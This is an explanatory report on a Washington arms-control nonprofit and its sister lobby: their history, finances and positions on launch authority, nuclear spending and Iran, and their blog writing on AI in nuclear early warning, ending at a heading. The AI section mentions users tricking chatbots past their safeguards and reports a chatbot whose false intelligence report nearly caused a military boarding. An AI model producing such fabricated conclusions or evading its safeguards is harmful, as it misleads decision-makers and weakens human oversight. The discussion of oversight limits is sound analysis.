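# The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation: nuclear risk policy and AI in nuclear command and control

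## How the Center and the Council for a Livable World work

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (the Center) is a research and education nonprofit in Washington, D.C., founded in 1980. Its stated mission is to reduce nuclear arsenals, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lower the risk of war by educating the public and policymakers. Its sister organization, the Council for a Livable World (the Council), which the physicist Leo Szilard started in 1962, lobbies Congress and raises money for candidates. The two now share an executive director, other staff and an office. Most of their work concerns long-standing nuclear questions, such as who can order a launch and how much the United States should spend on weapons, and a small, recent part concerns artificial intelligence.

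Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. Early warning is the first stage, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. The Council lobbies on the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the yearly law that sets US defense policy.

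### From a speaking tour to a lobby

Szilard had helped to bring the bomb about. He prepared the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to atomic weapons, and he worked on the Manhattan Project. Then in July 1945, as the Council for a Livable World recounts in its history of itself, he drafted a petition to President Harry Truman opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. The petition failed. By 1961 he had decided that clever proposals for arms control were not enough without some power behind them. Lanouette and Grufman (2012), in *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World*, trace the idea to a visit to Brandeis University that October, when someone asked him what to do about the arms race. (William Lanouette is Szilard's biographer and a former Council board member, so theirs is a friendly account.)

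Szilard tried the idea out on November 17, 1961, in a speech at Harvard titled "Are We on the Road to War?" He answered yes and proposed a council of scientists and scholars, backed by many supporters who would each pledge 2 percent of their income to candidates with the same aims. He first called it the Council for Abolishing War, then switched to the present name in January 1962 as he took the speech west.

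In a memorandum dated February 24, Szilard (1962) reported that his tour had taken him to nine universities and colleges in under three months. At the University of Oregon, where he had not expected much, 1,200 people came to hear him at three in the afternoon and 200 students came back the next day. At Western Reserve he found the student response "rather mediocre." A graduate student, Michael Brower, had handed out or mailed about 11,300 copies of the speech. Pledges came in more slowly. Ruth Adams, who went through Szilard's mail, estimated that he had about 400 firm promises of 2 percent.

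Szilard wanted 25,000 pledges but expected to get only 1,000 to 2,000 if he carried on as he was. He guessed that each pledge would cost about $2 to obtain, so he needed $50,000 in "seed money," some of which he hoped to raise at $300-a-plate dinners in New York and perhaps Beverly Hills. He also had what he called a hen-or-egg problem, because he could not ask anyone to serve on the council without saying who else had agreed to.

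The plan had been to find the 25,000 before building the political organization, but Szilard did not wait. The board first met on June 2, 1962, a date the Council marked in *It's our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020). The board chose Szilard and the Yale chemist William Doering as co-chairmen. In a 1963 fundraising memorandum, Szilard was still looking forward to the Council having 10,000 supporters.

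In that memorandum he also explains why he wanted the money to go to candidates. He had first thought of bringing scientists and scholars to Washington to reason with senators and officials, but then thought they would get only a hearing, because they could deliver "neither votes nor campaign contributions." He had noticed that members of Congress would give him a lucid account of the nuclear problem in private and then add, "Of course, I couldn't say this in public." He concluded that reason and money together might move them, though neither would alone.

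Szilard focused on the Senate because it votes on treaties, and he hoped for treaties with the Soviet Union, first to ban nuclear tests and later to limit weapons. Every state has two senators regardless of population, and a campaign in a thinly populated western state costs far less than one in New York. Senators also serve six-year terms, while representatives serve two-year terms. Lanouette and Grufman write that Szilard saw a western senator's treaty vote as a bargain.

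He estimated that 20,000 people with an average income of $10,000, each giving 1 or 2 percent, could raise $2 million to $4 million a year. Lanouette and Grufman write that he hoped for $25 million at first, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. Even 25,000 people with that income, each giving 2 percent, would raise only $5 million.

### How an endorsement works

The Council still follows this plan, though without the 2 percent pledge. Candidates for the House or Senate first fill in a questionnaire on defense spending, nuclear weapons policy and US wars in the Middle East. They then have an interview, according to Wikipedia's entry *Council for a Livable World*, before the Council decides whether to endorse them. The Council says in *Meet The Candidates* that it looks for people who will support arms control and non-proliferation, press for a more accountable Pentagon budget and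 put diplomacy ahead of conflict.

After that, the Council asks its supporters for money. Each endorsed candidate has a profile on the Council's website with a button for donating through ActBlue, an online fundraising platform. Supporters can also mail the Council a separate check for each campaign, which it forwards. The Council acts only as a conduit for these donations. It helped raise $1.5 million for candidates in the 2020 cycle, more than twice its own revenue for 2020, which was $702,131.

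The Council also gives to candidates through a political action committee, the Candidate Fund, mostly in tight races near election day. It accepts gifts to the fund only from its members, who pay $5 a year, and their immediate families. This is probably because of election law, which bars corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, from giving their own money to federal candidates and allows a membership organization's committee to solicit only a restricted group of people. The $5 fee raises little money, but paying it makes a supporter part of that group.

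In its first campaign, in 1962, the Council recommended three Senate candidates. Supporters made their checks out to the candidates and sent them to the Council, which forwarded them. By Szilard's account, more than $20,000 went to George McGovern in South Dakota, who won by a few hundred votes and became the state's first Democratic senator in 26 years. The other two received over $10,000 and over $4,000, and both won. In the fall of 1963 the Council forwarded another $30,000 to three sitting senators (Burdick, Moss and McGee) so they could start their re-election campaigns early.

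The Council keeps a running total of the members of Congress it has "helped elect." The latest figure is more than 400, as of 2023. Several older totals are still in circulation:

- 359, on the Council's page *Legacy in Congress*. A profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Council for a Livable World*, gives the same number alongside fundraising for the 2014 elections, which suggests its age.
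- 360, in Wikipedia's entry, made up of 134 senators and 226 representatives.
- "Nearly 400," in the birthday list of June 2020.
- 400, in an anniversary post by the Council for a Livable World (2022).

These mostly look like one tally at different dates, on pages that nobody has updated.

None of the totals measures influence. The Council's *House Victories* reports that 25 of its 35 House candidates won in 2018, and that with 14 Senate winners its overall success rate was 78 percent. But the Council chooses whom to back. It said its plan for the 2026 cycle was to protect vulnerable incumbents it already knew and to find challengers who could be "decisive." Incumbents usually win, even many who look vulnerable, and challengers promising enough to attract the Council tend to attract other donors too. 2018 was also a good year for Democrats, who took the House. Crediting the endorsement would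 require comparing these candidates with similar ones in similar races who did not receive it, which a list of winners doesn't allow. McGovern's race is about the strongest case for the Council's influence. The margin was so thin that the $20,000 may well have decided the race, but so may anything else that swayed a few hundred South Dakota voters.

### Two legal bodies in one office

The Center's own history and its tax return both give 1980 as its founding year, 18 years after the Council's. The history mentions no earlier name. The Org's *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, a profile in an online directory of organization charts, describes the Center as originally the Council's research branch. That is plausible, but a directory profile is weak evidence.

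Wikipedia's entry on the Council wrongly gives 1999 as a formation date, though the group was sending checks to McGovern in 1962. InfluenceWatch's *Council for a Livable World* lists July 1, 1999 as the date of the Council's tax exemption, and someone probably mistook that for its founding date.

The Center and the Council are separate organizations because of tax law. The Center is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the Center may not support or oppose any candidate for office and may lobby only as a limited part of its work. The Council is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization. Its donors get no deduction, but it may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. So the Center can publish an analysis of a weapons program, and the Council can ask senators to vote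 against it and can raise money for those who do. When a bill on AI and nuclear launch came before Congress in 2023, the Council endorsed it.

The latest budgets are for 2024. The figures below come from the Center's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) and ProPublica's *Council For A Livable World*, a page that compiles the Council's tax filings.

| | The Center | The Council |
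|---|---|---|
| Tax status | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) |
| Deductible gifts | Yes | No |
| Candidate endorsements | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Revenue, 2024 | $1,289,993 | $327,941 |
| Expenses, 2024 | $1,490,265 | $343,363 |
| Net assets, end of 2024 | $6,194,652 | $87,383 |

Both organizations are small. The Council's revenue has fallen every year since 2019, when it was $738,162, while contributions to the Center rose from $424,846 in 2020 to $1,380,928 in 2023 before falling to $1,109,549. The Center overspent by about $200,000 in 2024, largely because its payroll grew by a third, but investment gains more than covered the gap. The Center has several years of spending in reserve, and the Council has about three months' worth.

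The Center, the richer of the two organizations, helps fund the Council. Grantable's *Council for a Livable World*, a profile built from tax filings, shows five grants from the Center to the Council between 2020 and 2024, totaling $831,451. The Center made $175,000 in grants in 2024. If all of that went to the Council, it was more than half of the Council's revenue that year. A charity may legally fund a 501(c)(4) if the money is not spent on elections and any lobbying it pays for stays within the charity's own lobbying limit.

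The Center and the Council have separate boards, and no one sat on both in 2024. That year the former ambassador Peter Galbraith chaired the Center's ten-member board, and Jules Zacher, whose Philadelphia law firm also sponsors the Council, chaired the Council's. The two organizations share a suite on First Street NE and some staff. Both pay the executive director and the controller, and Connor Murray is a research analyst at the Center as well as the Council's political director, who receives candidates' questions about endorsements.

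### The people and what they publish

John Tierney runs both organizations. The press release *Former Congressman John Tierney named Executive Director* announced his appointment on February 24, 2016, and he started on March 1. He still held the post in November 2026. Tierney represented a Massachusetts district in the House for nine terms, sat on the Intelligence Committee and chaired a national security subcommittee. His hearings there on missile defense impressed the Center's board. According to his staff biography, *John Tierney*, the Council regularly endorsed him while he was in Congress.

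Robert Gard, a retired lieutenant general who had served in Korea and Vietnam, was for many years the best-known military voice at the Center. He joined as a consultant, became senior military fellow, then a board member and chairman, and was chairman emeritus from 2015. The Center announced his death on April 14, 2026, in *On the Passing of Chairman Emeritus Robert Gard*. In it, John Isaacs, a former executive director of the Council, remembered him as "very credible." A general's credibility was valuable to an organization that argues against weapons the Pentagon wants.

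John Erath, the senior policy director, oversees the policy work. He spent 30 years in government, much of it on arms control, and according to The Cipher Brief's *John Erath*, his last assignment there was two years covering Europe on the National Security Council staff. *Meet the Staff* also lists Murray and Shawn Rostker as research analysts, Emma Sandifer as program coordinator, Anna Schumann and Farah Sonde in communications, Cain Farmer as controller and Isaacs as senior fellow. None of the titles listed there mentions AI. Two more names appeared during 2026. The Center introduced Conor Donlevy as its newest team member in May, and Cameron Lopez was among the staff who wrote down their memories of September 11 for its 25th anniversary.

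The Center publishes much of its work under the name Nukes of Hazard, which is both a blog and a podcast. The intended audience is the media, the public and members of Congress, the groups the Center names on its ActBlue donation page, *Donate to Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*. Staff write many of the blog posts, and interns also contribute. The podcast features both staff and outside experts. In an episode released in October 2026 and recorded at the Center's annual conference on the Pentagon budget, four experts, including Center board member Tess Bridgeman, discussed the costs of war. For a four-part series on the same budget, the Center sent its team to Omaha and elsewhere to ask what military spending costs people outside Washington.

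The blog also has a guest series, Next Up in Arms Control, for writers from outside the staff. It carries a disclaimer that publication does not mean the Center endorses the argument. A Next Up article is therefore evidence of its author's views, while a fact sheet or press statement gives the Center's own position. Signed posts by staff and interns fall between the two. They carry no disclaimer, but a summer intern's post is a weaker guide to the Center's position than a statement from Tierney or Erath.

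## What the Center argues on launch authority, first use, spending and Iran

Only the president can order a US nuclear launch, and nobody else has to consent. Much of the Center's case for changing US nuclear policy depends on this power, which specialists call sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive."

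### From warning to launch

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. The data would go to the air defense command NORAD in Colorado, to the Pentagon's command center, and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces. Teams there would judge how sure they were that the attack was real. Ground radars could confirm it about ten minutes after launch. Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research arm). Missiles from a submarine near the coast might take half that.

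If the attack looks real, officers set up an emergency conference. They would normally bring in increasingly senior people, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander describes the strike options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may add advice. Some of these people may be unreachable, and the president can ignore those who do take part.

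The president then chooses from a book of prepared strikes, which a former aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu." A military aide always stays close by with the book in a briefcase called the "football." The president can also do nothing or ask STRATCOM to draw up a new strike, though in a crisis there is time to plan only a small one. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide.

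To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the biscuit. The code proves who is speaking but doesn't unlock any weapons. The Pentagon center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the unlocking codes, and can transmit it within a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. They can launch land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as little as two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles about 15 minutes after, and the missiles can't be recalled once launched.

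### Who could refuse

Several people could delay a launch order, but few could stop it. If the warning teams decide that the data don't show an attack, the president may never get a call. Advisers can object but can't veto the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command.

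The senior officer at the command center and the STRATCOM commander are the people most likely to refuse a launch order. Military law obliges them to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and they would know enough about the situation to judge. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once ran STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who got such a call unexpectedly should answer that "we need more information." Missile crews would know much less, because they can check an order's codes but not the reasons for it. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 missiles, and only two crews are needed to launch them, so the missiles could still be launched if the other three crews refused.

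The Center addresses this point in its answers to common questions about no first use, a commitment never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. It quotes the Congressional Research Service's judgment that military objections would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Past attempts to check a president's launch authority were improvised. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. Milley gave similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term, though neither he nor Schlesinger had the authority to block a launch.

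Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, both think a president is very unlikely to suddenly decide to start a nuclear war, which is the usual fear, since with no attack under way the officers would have time to ask questions and call in others. Weaver worries more about a president who is "erratic in a war," when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful. That seems right, and it makes a stronger case against sole authority than the usual fear does. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because Congress and the courts are least willing to constrain a president in wartime.

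### The argument over speed

The ten-minute limit comes from the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Submarines at sea can survive an attack and fire later, but Russia knows where the ICBM silos are, so a president who waits may lose those missiles.

Critics of launch on warning point to the false alarms of the Cold War. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want the United States to take its ICBMs off alert and give up launch on warning. Their opponents reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that nobody would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. Weaver also objects that the guidance systems of the current missiles, the Minuteman IIIs, were built to run continuously and often fail to restart after maintenance. And if both countries took their missiles off alert,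 Weaver argues, a crisis could set off a race to put them back on alert, with an advantage to whoever finished first.

The restart problem applies to old hardware, and a new missile could be designed without it. The race is a more serious worry, though it matters less if enough submarines are at sea to make a first strike pointless. Weaver himself says the president would have less need to launch the ICBMs on warning in a crisis, with more submarines at sea and bombers on alert.

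### No first use

A president who strikes first is usually not racing against incoming missiles, so there may be time to consult Congress. The Center's fact sheet on no first use lists two bills. The No First Use Act, from Representative Adam Smith and Senator Elizabeth Warren, would simply make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, from Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, would keep the option but hand the decision to Congress. (The Center's pages still give an old Senate number for it. The current bill is S. 192.)

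Lieu and Markey first introduced their bill in September 2016. The 2025 version would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had expressly authorized the strike in a declaration of war. The official summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, defines such a strike as a nuclear attack on an enemy "without confirming that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. According to PolicySoup's page on the same bill, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must provide that confirmation.

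That definition may cover more than the bill's title suggests. Missiles in the air have not yet struck anything, so, read literally, the bill would also rule out launch on warning. A president's lawyers would surely argue that an attack counts as a strike from the moment of launch, and the summary doesn't resolve this. Because the bill requires a declaration of war, it would in practice come close to banning first use. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have fought many wars since without asking for a declaration.

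Knight-Boyle sees a constitutional difficulty here, because once a war has begun the president directs US forces as commander in chief, and Congress may not be able to bar him from using one particular weapon. She has a similar doubt about a bill from Representative Scott Peters that would require the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and lawful. That would give an unelected official something like a veto over an elected one. Congress has not yet had to face either question. Congress Docket shows no action on the Senate version of the Lieu-Markey bill since Markey introduced it on January 22, 2025.

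The main argument against no first use concerns allies. The United States has long extended its nuclear protection to more than 30 allies and partners, as Chomsky notes in *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*, and some of them face neighbors with larger armies. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea all lobbied against no first use when Barack Obama considered it, according to Causes' *Should the U.S. Adopt a No First Use Policy for Nuclear Weapons?* Obama's defense secretary, Ash Carter, reportedly warned that other countries would see the pledge as "a sign of weakness," according to *Bill Introduced to Prohibit US First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 article on Lieu's website. Opponents also want to leave an enemy unsure whether a chemical or biological attack would bring a nuclear response.

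The Center answers with a 2017 statement by Joe Biden, then vice president, that he and Obama were confident they could deter non-nuclear threats "through other means." This is a fair reply on military grounds because US conventional forces are strong. It is weaker as an appeal to authority, because Biden did not adopt no first use when he became president. His 2022 nuclear policy review kept the option of nuclear use in "extreme circumstances." The statement also doesn't address the allies' worry about whether they would still believe in American protection. If they stopped believing in it, some might build nuclear weapons of their own, which would be a bad result for an organization devoted to non-proliferation.

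In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. The Center also points out that cities and states have passed resolutions supporting no first use, though these don't bind the federal government.

### Reading a budget request

The Center's basic product on spending is a set of tables showing what each nuclear program would gain or lose under the proposed budget. The Pentagon sends Congress thousands of pages of budget justification each year, with purchases and research in separate documents, and the warheads are in the Energy Department's budget. The Center's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) collects the nuclear programs from these documents. It also combines the money the administration requested through the regular budget and through reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets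 the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Combining them matters this year because $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request depends on reconciliation.

The administration requested $98 billion for nuclear weapons, $11 billion more than a year earlier. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) gives the Pentagon's share as $71.4 billion, up 15 percent, which matches the Center's figure. The Center puts 2025 inflation at 2.7 percent.

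| Program | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel ICBM | $5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| W87-1 warhead for Sentinel | $649 million | $913 million |
| Columbia-class submarine | $9.6 billion | $16.1 billion |
| B-21 bomber | $10 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Long-range air-launched cruise missile (LRSO) | $788 million | $1.5 billion |
| Sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N) | $1.9 billion | $0 |
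| W80-5 warhead for SLCM-N | $586 million | $0 |

The increases in the Center's tables are not all comparable. The $11 billion increase compares one request with another, while the program figures compare a request with what Congress provided. The line for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that makes the warheads, also contains an error. The Center gives the increase as $7.4 billion, but the agency's total goes from $30 billion to $33 billion, and its separate accounts add up to an increase of about $3.6 billion.

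The zero for the sea-launched cruise missile is the most puzzling number, and the briefing book doesn't explain it. The Navy is still acquiring the missile and may have it by the end of the decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). One possible reason for the zero is that the 2025 reconciliation law gave the program about $2 billion that the Navy can spend over several years. The Center has not won the argument over the missile, although someone who read only the table could conclude that it had.

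### What the new weapons are for

The government is replacing all three parts of its nuclear force (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) at about the same time, mainly because they are old. The Minuteman III missile, for example, entered service in 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that running and modernizing the force will cost $946 billion over ten years. That averages about $95 billion a year. The 2027 request is already slightly higher, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same things.

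Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, has had the most visible cost overruns. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Costs for U.S. Nuclear Weapon Programs Continue to Spiral Out of Control* that the program triggered a "critical" breach of the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 2024. After such a breach, the law requires the Pentagon to cancel the program unless it certifies it as essential. The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024 at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the earlier estimate, and Congress has kept funding it. The Council wrote after the 2024 election that the country does "not need to build more intercontinental ballistic missiles."

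In "A Costly Silence," its autumn 2026 series from Omaha, the Center tried to explain why overruns like this have so few consequences. According to its *Nuclear Weapons Spending* page, one episode is about why Congress keeps paying contractors that exceed their budgets, and treats improper influence as part of the answer. Nebraska was a pointed choice because STRATCOM is a large employer there.

The Center objects to the sea-launched missile's purpose as well as its cost. The missile is a tactical weapon, meaning a shorter-range and usually less powerful one for use in a regional war. The Center has argued that it would "weaken the U.S. Navy's conventional warfighting duties" and that existing bombs and air-launched missiles can do the same job. This account of the Center's objections comes from *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (Trachtenberg, 2026), which sets out to refute them.

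Among supporters of the missile, the Heritage Foundation (2025) argues that Russia and China have a large lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons and that the United States has no credible answer to them. Amato (2026), in *Not Imaginary*, also argues that there is a real gap in deterrence and that low-yield weapons would close it. Supporters fear that an enemy losing a war might use one small nuclear weapon, expecting a US president to back down rather than reply with a far larger one.

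In *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, a reply from the Center's staff, Donlevy (2026) doubts that a nuclear exchange can stay limited once it has started, and thinks that weapons that look more usable make first use more likely. He also notes that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping reaffirmed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

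Donlevy's strongest argument is his doubt that a nuclear war could be kept limited, since no one has ever tested the idea and a mistake would be irreversible. The rest of his case is less convincing. He points out that China has about 620 warheads against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, but the other side is concerned about shorter-range weapons, and those totals don't show how many of them each country has. The Shenzhen statement doesn't do much to settle the dispute either, because a supporter of the missile can agree with all of it and still believe that having small weapons prevents war. Donlevy also writes that the United States is building more tactical weapons for the first time in decades. Yet the Arms Control Association, which also opposes the new weapons, counts the W76-2 as an existing tactical weapon. The W76-2 is a low-yield submarine warhead that the Navy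 first deployed around the end of 2019. It helps the Center's case, because it weakens the claim that the United States has no small nuclear option to offer a president.

In Congress, by contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would authorize two more "theater-range" nuclear weapons on top of the sea-launched missile, according to Donlevy. The Pentagon is also planning new guidance that gives tactical weapons a larger role, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August. The Association sees one possible benefit in this, since less emphasis on long-range forces might help avoid an arms race in them.

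### The end of New START

No treaty now prevents such a race. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. In January 2025, the Council had urged Trump to keep to the treaty's limits, citing a post in which the Center's John Erath argued that doing so would be consistent with an "America First" policy. A year later, the Council warned supporters of the first period in more than 50 years without constraints on the two largest arsenals.

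Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the numerical limits, and Russian officials complain that the Trump administration showed little interest. The administration wants China included, but China has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller. The three leaders promised in Shenzhen to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but a dialogue would not by itself limit any country's weapons. The Center has to argue for restraint in nuclear spending while neither Russia nor China is obliged to show restraint.

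### The Iran deal

The Center and the Council had more success in 2015, when they defended the nuclear agreement with Iran. The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and its stockpile at 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. It also had to accept closer inspection and rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium. In return, it got sanctions relief.

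Congress had 60 days to reject the agreement. The Council lobbied for it, and Robert Gard of the Center joined three dozen retired generals and admirals in an open letter of support. On September 10, 2015, 42 senators blocked a resolution of disapproval, so Obama didn't have to veto it. It is impossible to tell how many of them the Council persuaded, since the White House was lobbying the same people.

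The Center argues that the Iran nuclear deal was working when Trump abandoned it in May 2018, and inspections support this. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for about a year after the US withdrawal, then began to break them in mid-2019. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The US withdrawal was probably not the only cause of this buildup, since Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant.

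Critics of the deal objected that it put no limits on Iran's missiles, which a separate UN resolution addressed only weakly, and that its limits would expire too soon. The cap on centrifuges would have begun to loosen in 2026, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles would have lapsed in 2031. Both complaints are accurate, but leaving the deal did nothing about the missiles and ended the uranium limits more than a decade early. The critics' best answer is that sanctions might have forced Iran into a stricter agreement, but sanctions produced no such agreement in the seven years between the withdrawal and the bombing.

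Since the 2026 war, one argument on the Center's *Nukes of Hazard* blog has been that bombing has limits too. In an October post, Rana Agahi, an intern whose grandmother came from Natanz, wrote that bombs can destroy centrifuges and laboratories but not what the scientists have learned.

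## What the Center has published on AI in nuclear command and control

The Center has published only one fact sheet and four blog posts about AI in NC3 in just over three years. The *Fact Sheet* (2023) on artificial intelligence has no byline, so it is the only one of the five that gives the organization's own position. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) is by a summer policy intern, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) is by the fall intern who also wrote about Natanz. *With AI, regulations must come before benefits* (Macartney, 2023) gives no job title for Macartney. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) is a guest post in the Next Up series, with the series' usual disclaimer. Getto had recently finished a master's degree in conflict resolution at Brandeis.

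The Center's *Artificial Intelligence* archive adds a few loosely related items, including a fact sheet on cyber tools, a guest post on cyberattacks and a 2023 podcast episode on open-source intelligence. The archive lists no signed staff article on AI in NC3, but it omits Higgins's post and the AI fact sheet, which the Center filed under "Emerging Technology," so it may be missing other items too.

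The fact sheet, which the Center updated in December 2024, is mostly about definitions and proliferation. In it, the Center warns that users can trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards, and that an AI system for drug discovery produced a long list of new nerve agents in 2022. Only two sentences are about NC3. The first covers the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear use. In the second, the Center says that policymakers, fearing instability, have acted to stop the military from adopting AI for nuclear command "prematurely," a word that leaves open whether the Center would accept it later. The Center's arguments about NC3 are all in its blog posts.

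### Detecting a launch

Early warning is already partly automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results. Agahi is the most specific of the four about what machine learning could add. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. A system could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors is attractive because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

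Macartney worries that fog or rain could mislead a system that relies on satellite images. Both Macartney and Higgins point out that there is hardly any data from real nuclear attacks to train AI on. Macartney counts two attacks, neither of which involved a missile.

The shortage of data is less of a problem at this stage because countries test missiles often, as Macartney notes, and each test produces a heat signature and a track that software can learn from. But the tests can't show how a real attack differs from a launch that only looks like one. That limitation matters more later, when someone has to decide what a launch means.

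### Combining the data

Analysts then have to combine the satellite, radar and intelligence data. Higgins and Agahi both think AI could do this faster than people. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, plans to develop technology that finds connections human analysts might miss.

AI might also find connections that aren't there. In September 2026 CNN reported that, during the war with Iran that spring, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Churchill (2026) summarizes the story in *The gate that was never there*, writing that a chatbot had combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. Planes were already in the air when officials realized that AI had generated the report. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*,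 Keating (2026) sees the incident as showing the limits of keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to take or approve a step before a system can proceed. People caught the error only after others had planned an operation around it.

Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data sets, so that bad data in one set is less likely to cause a mistake. This helps less if the algorithms make the same mistakes. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the difference can be.

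Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. Over 10 million periods there would be 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, even though it sounds very accurate. The next case adds a second system with the same rates and counts only the periods in which both give an alarm.

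| Over 10 million periods | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two fully independent systems | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Second system repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 98 | 100 | About 50% |

Even a modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit. (Requiring both systems to agree also means missing two attacks in a hundred instead of one.)

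Satellites and ground radars should be fairly close to the independent case, because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves. Two algorithms reading the same satellite feed are probably closer to the bottom row. Different training data would help if one set contained bad examples, but it wouldn't help much if the feed were misleading. Since real attacks are rare, both training sets would probably draw on similar missile tests and simulations. Higgins also advises that decision-makers should always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources, which is a more valuable protection than using different training data.

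### Judging the threat

The best-known false alarm came just after midnight on September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command center outside Moscow, when the warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) describes a siren and the word "launch" flashing on the screen. *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (Matey-Coste, 2026) recounts that the system gave the report its highest reliability rating at a time when many Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was likely.

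Petrov decided the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. He knew the system was new and untested, and he later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the satellite alarm, an error close to the kind Macartney has in mind.

Getto uses the incident to argue that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, nearly ended the world. It is an odd example, since Petrov is famous for doubting the machine. Getto argues more convincingly that Petrov had one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it, while a modern system might have given him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

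His reasoning about the five missiles also supports Agahi's main objection. Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

The political situation affects the calculation above by changing the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. If a crisis raises that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the same alarm from a single system is real rises from 9 percent to about 91 percent. Nobody can measure the starting figure from past attacks, and people can badly misjudge it too. A leader who already expects an attack, as many in Moscow did in 1983, will find a false alarm very convincing.

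### Briefing the president

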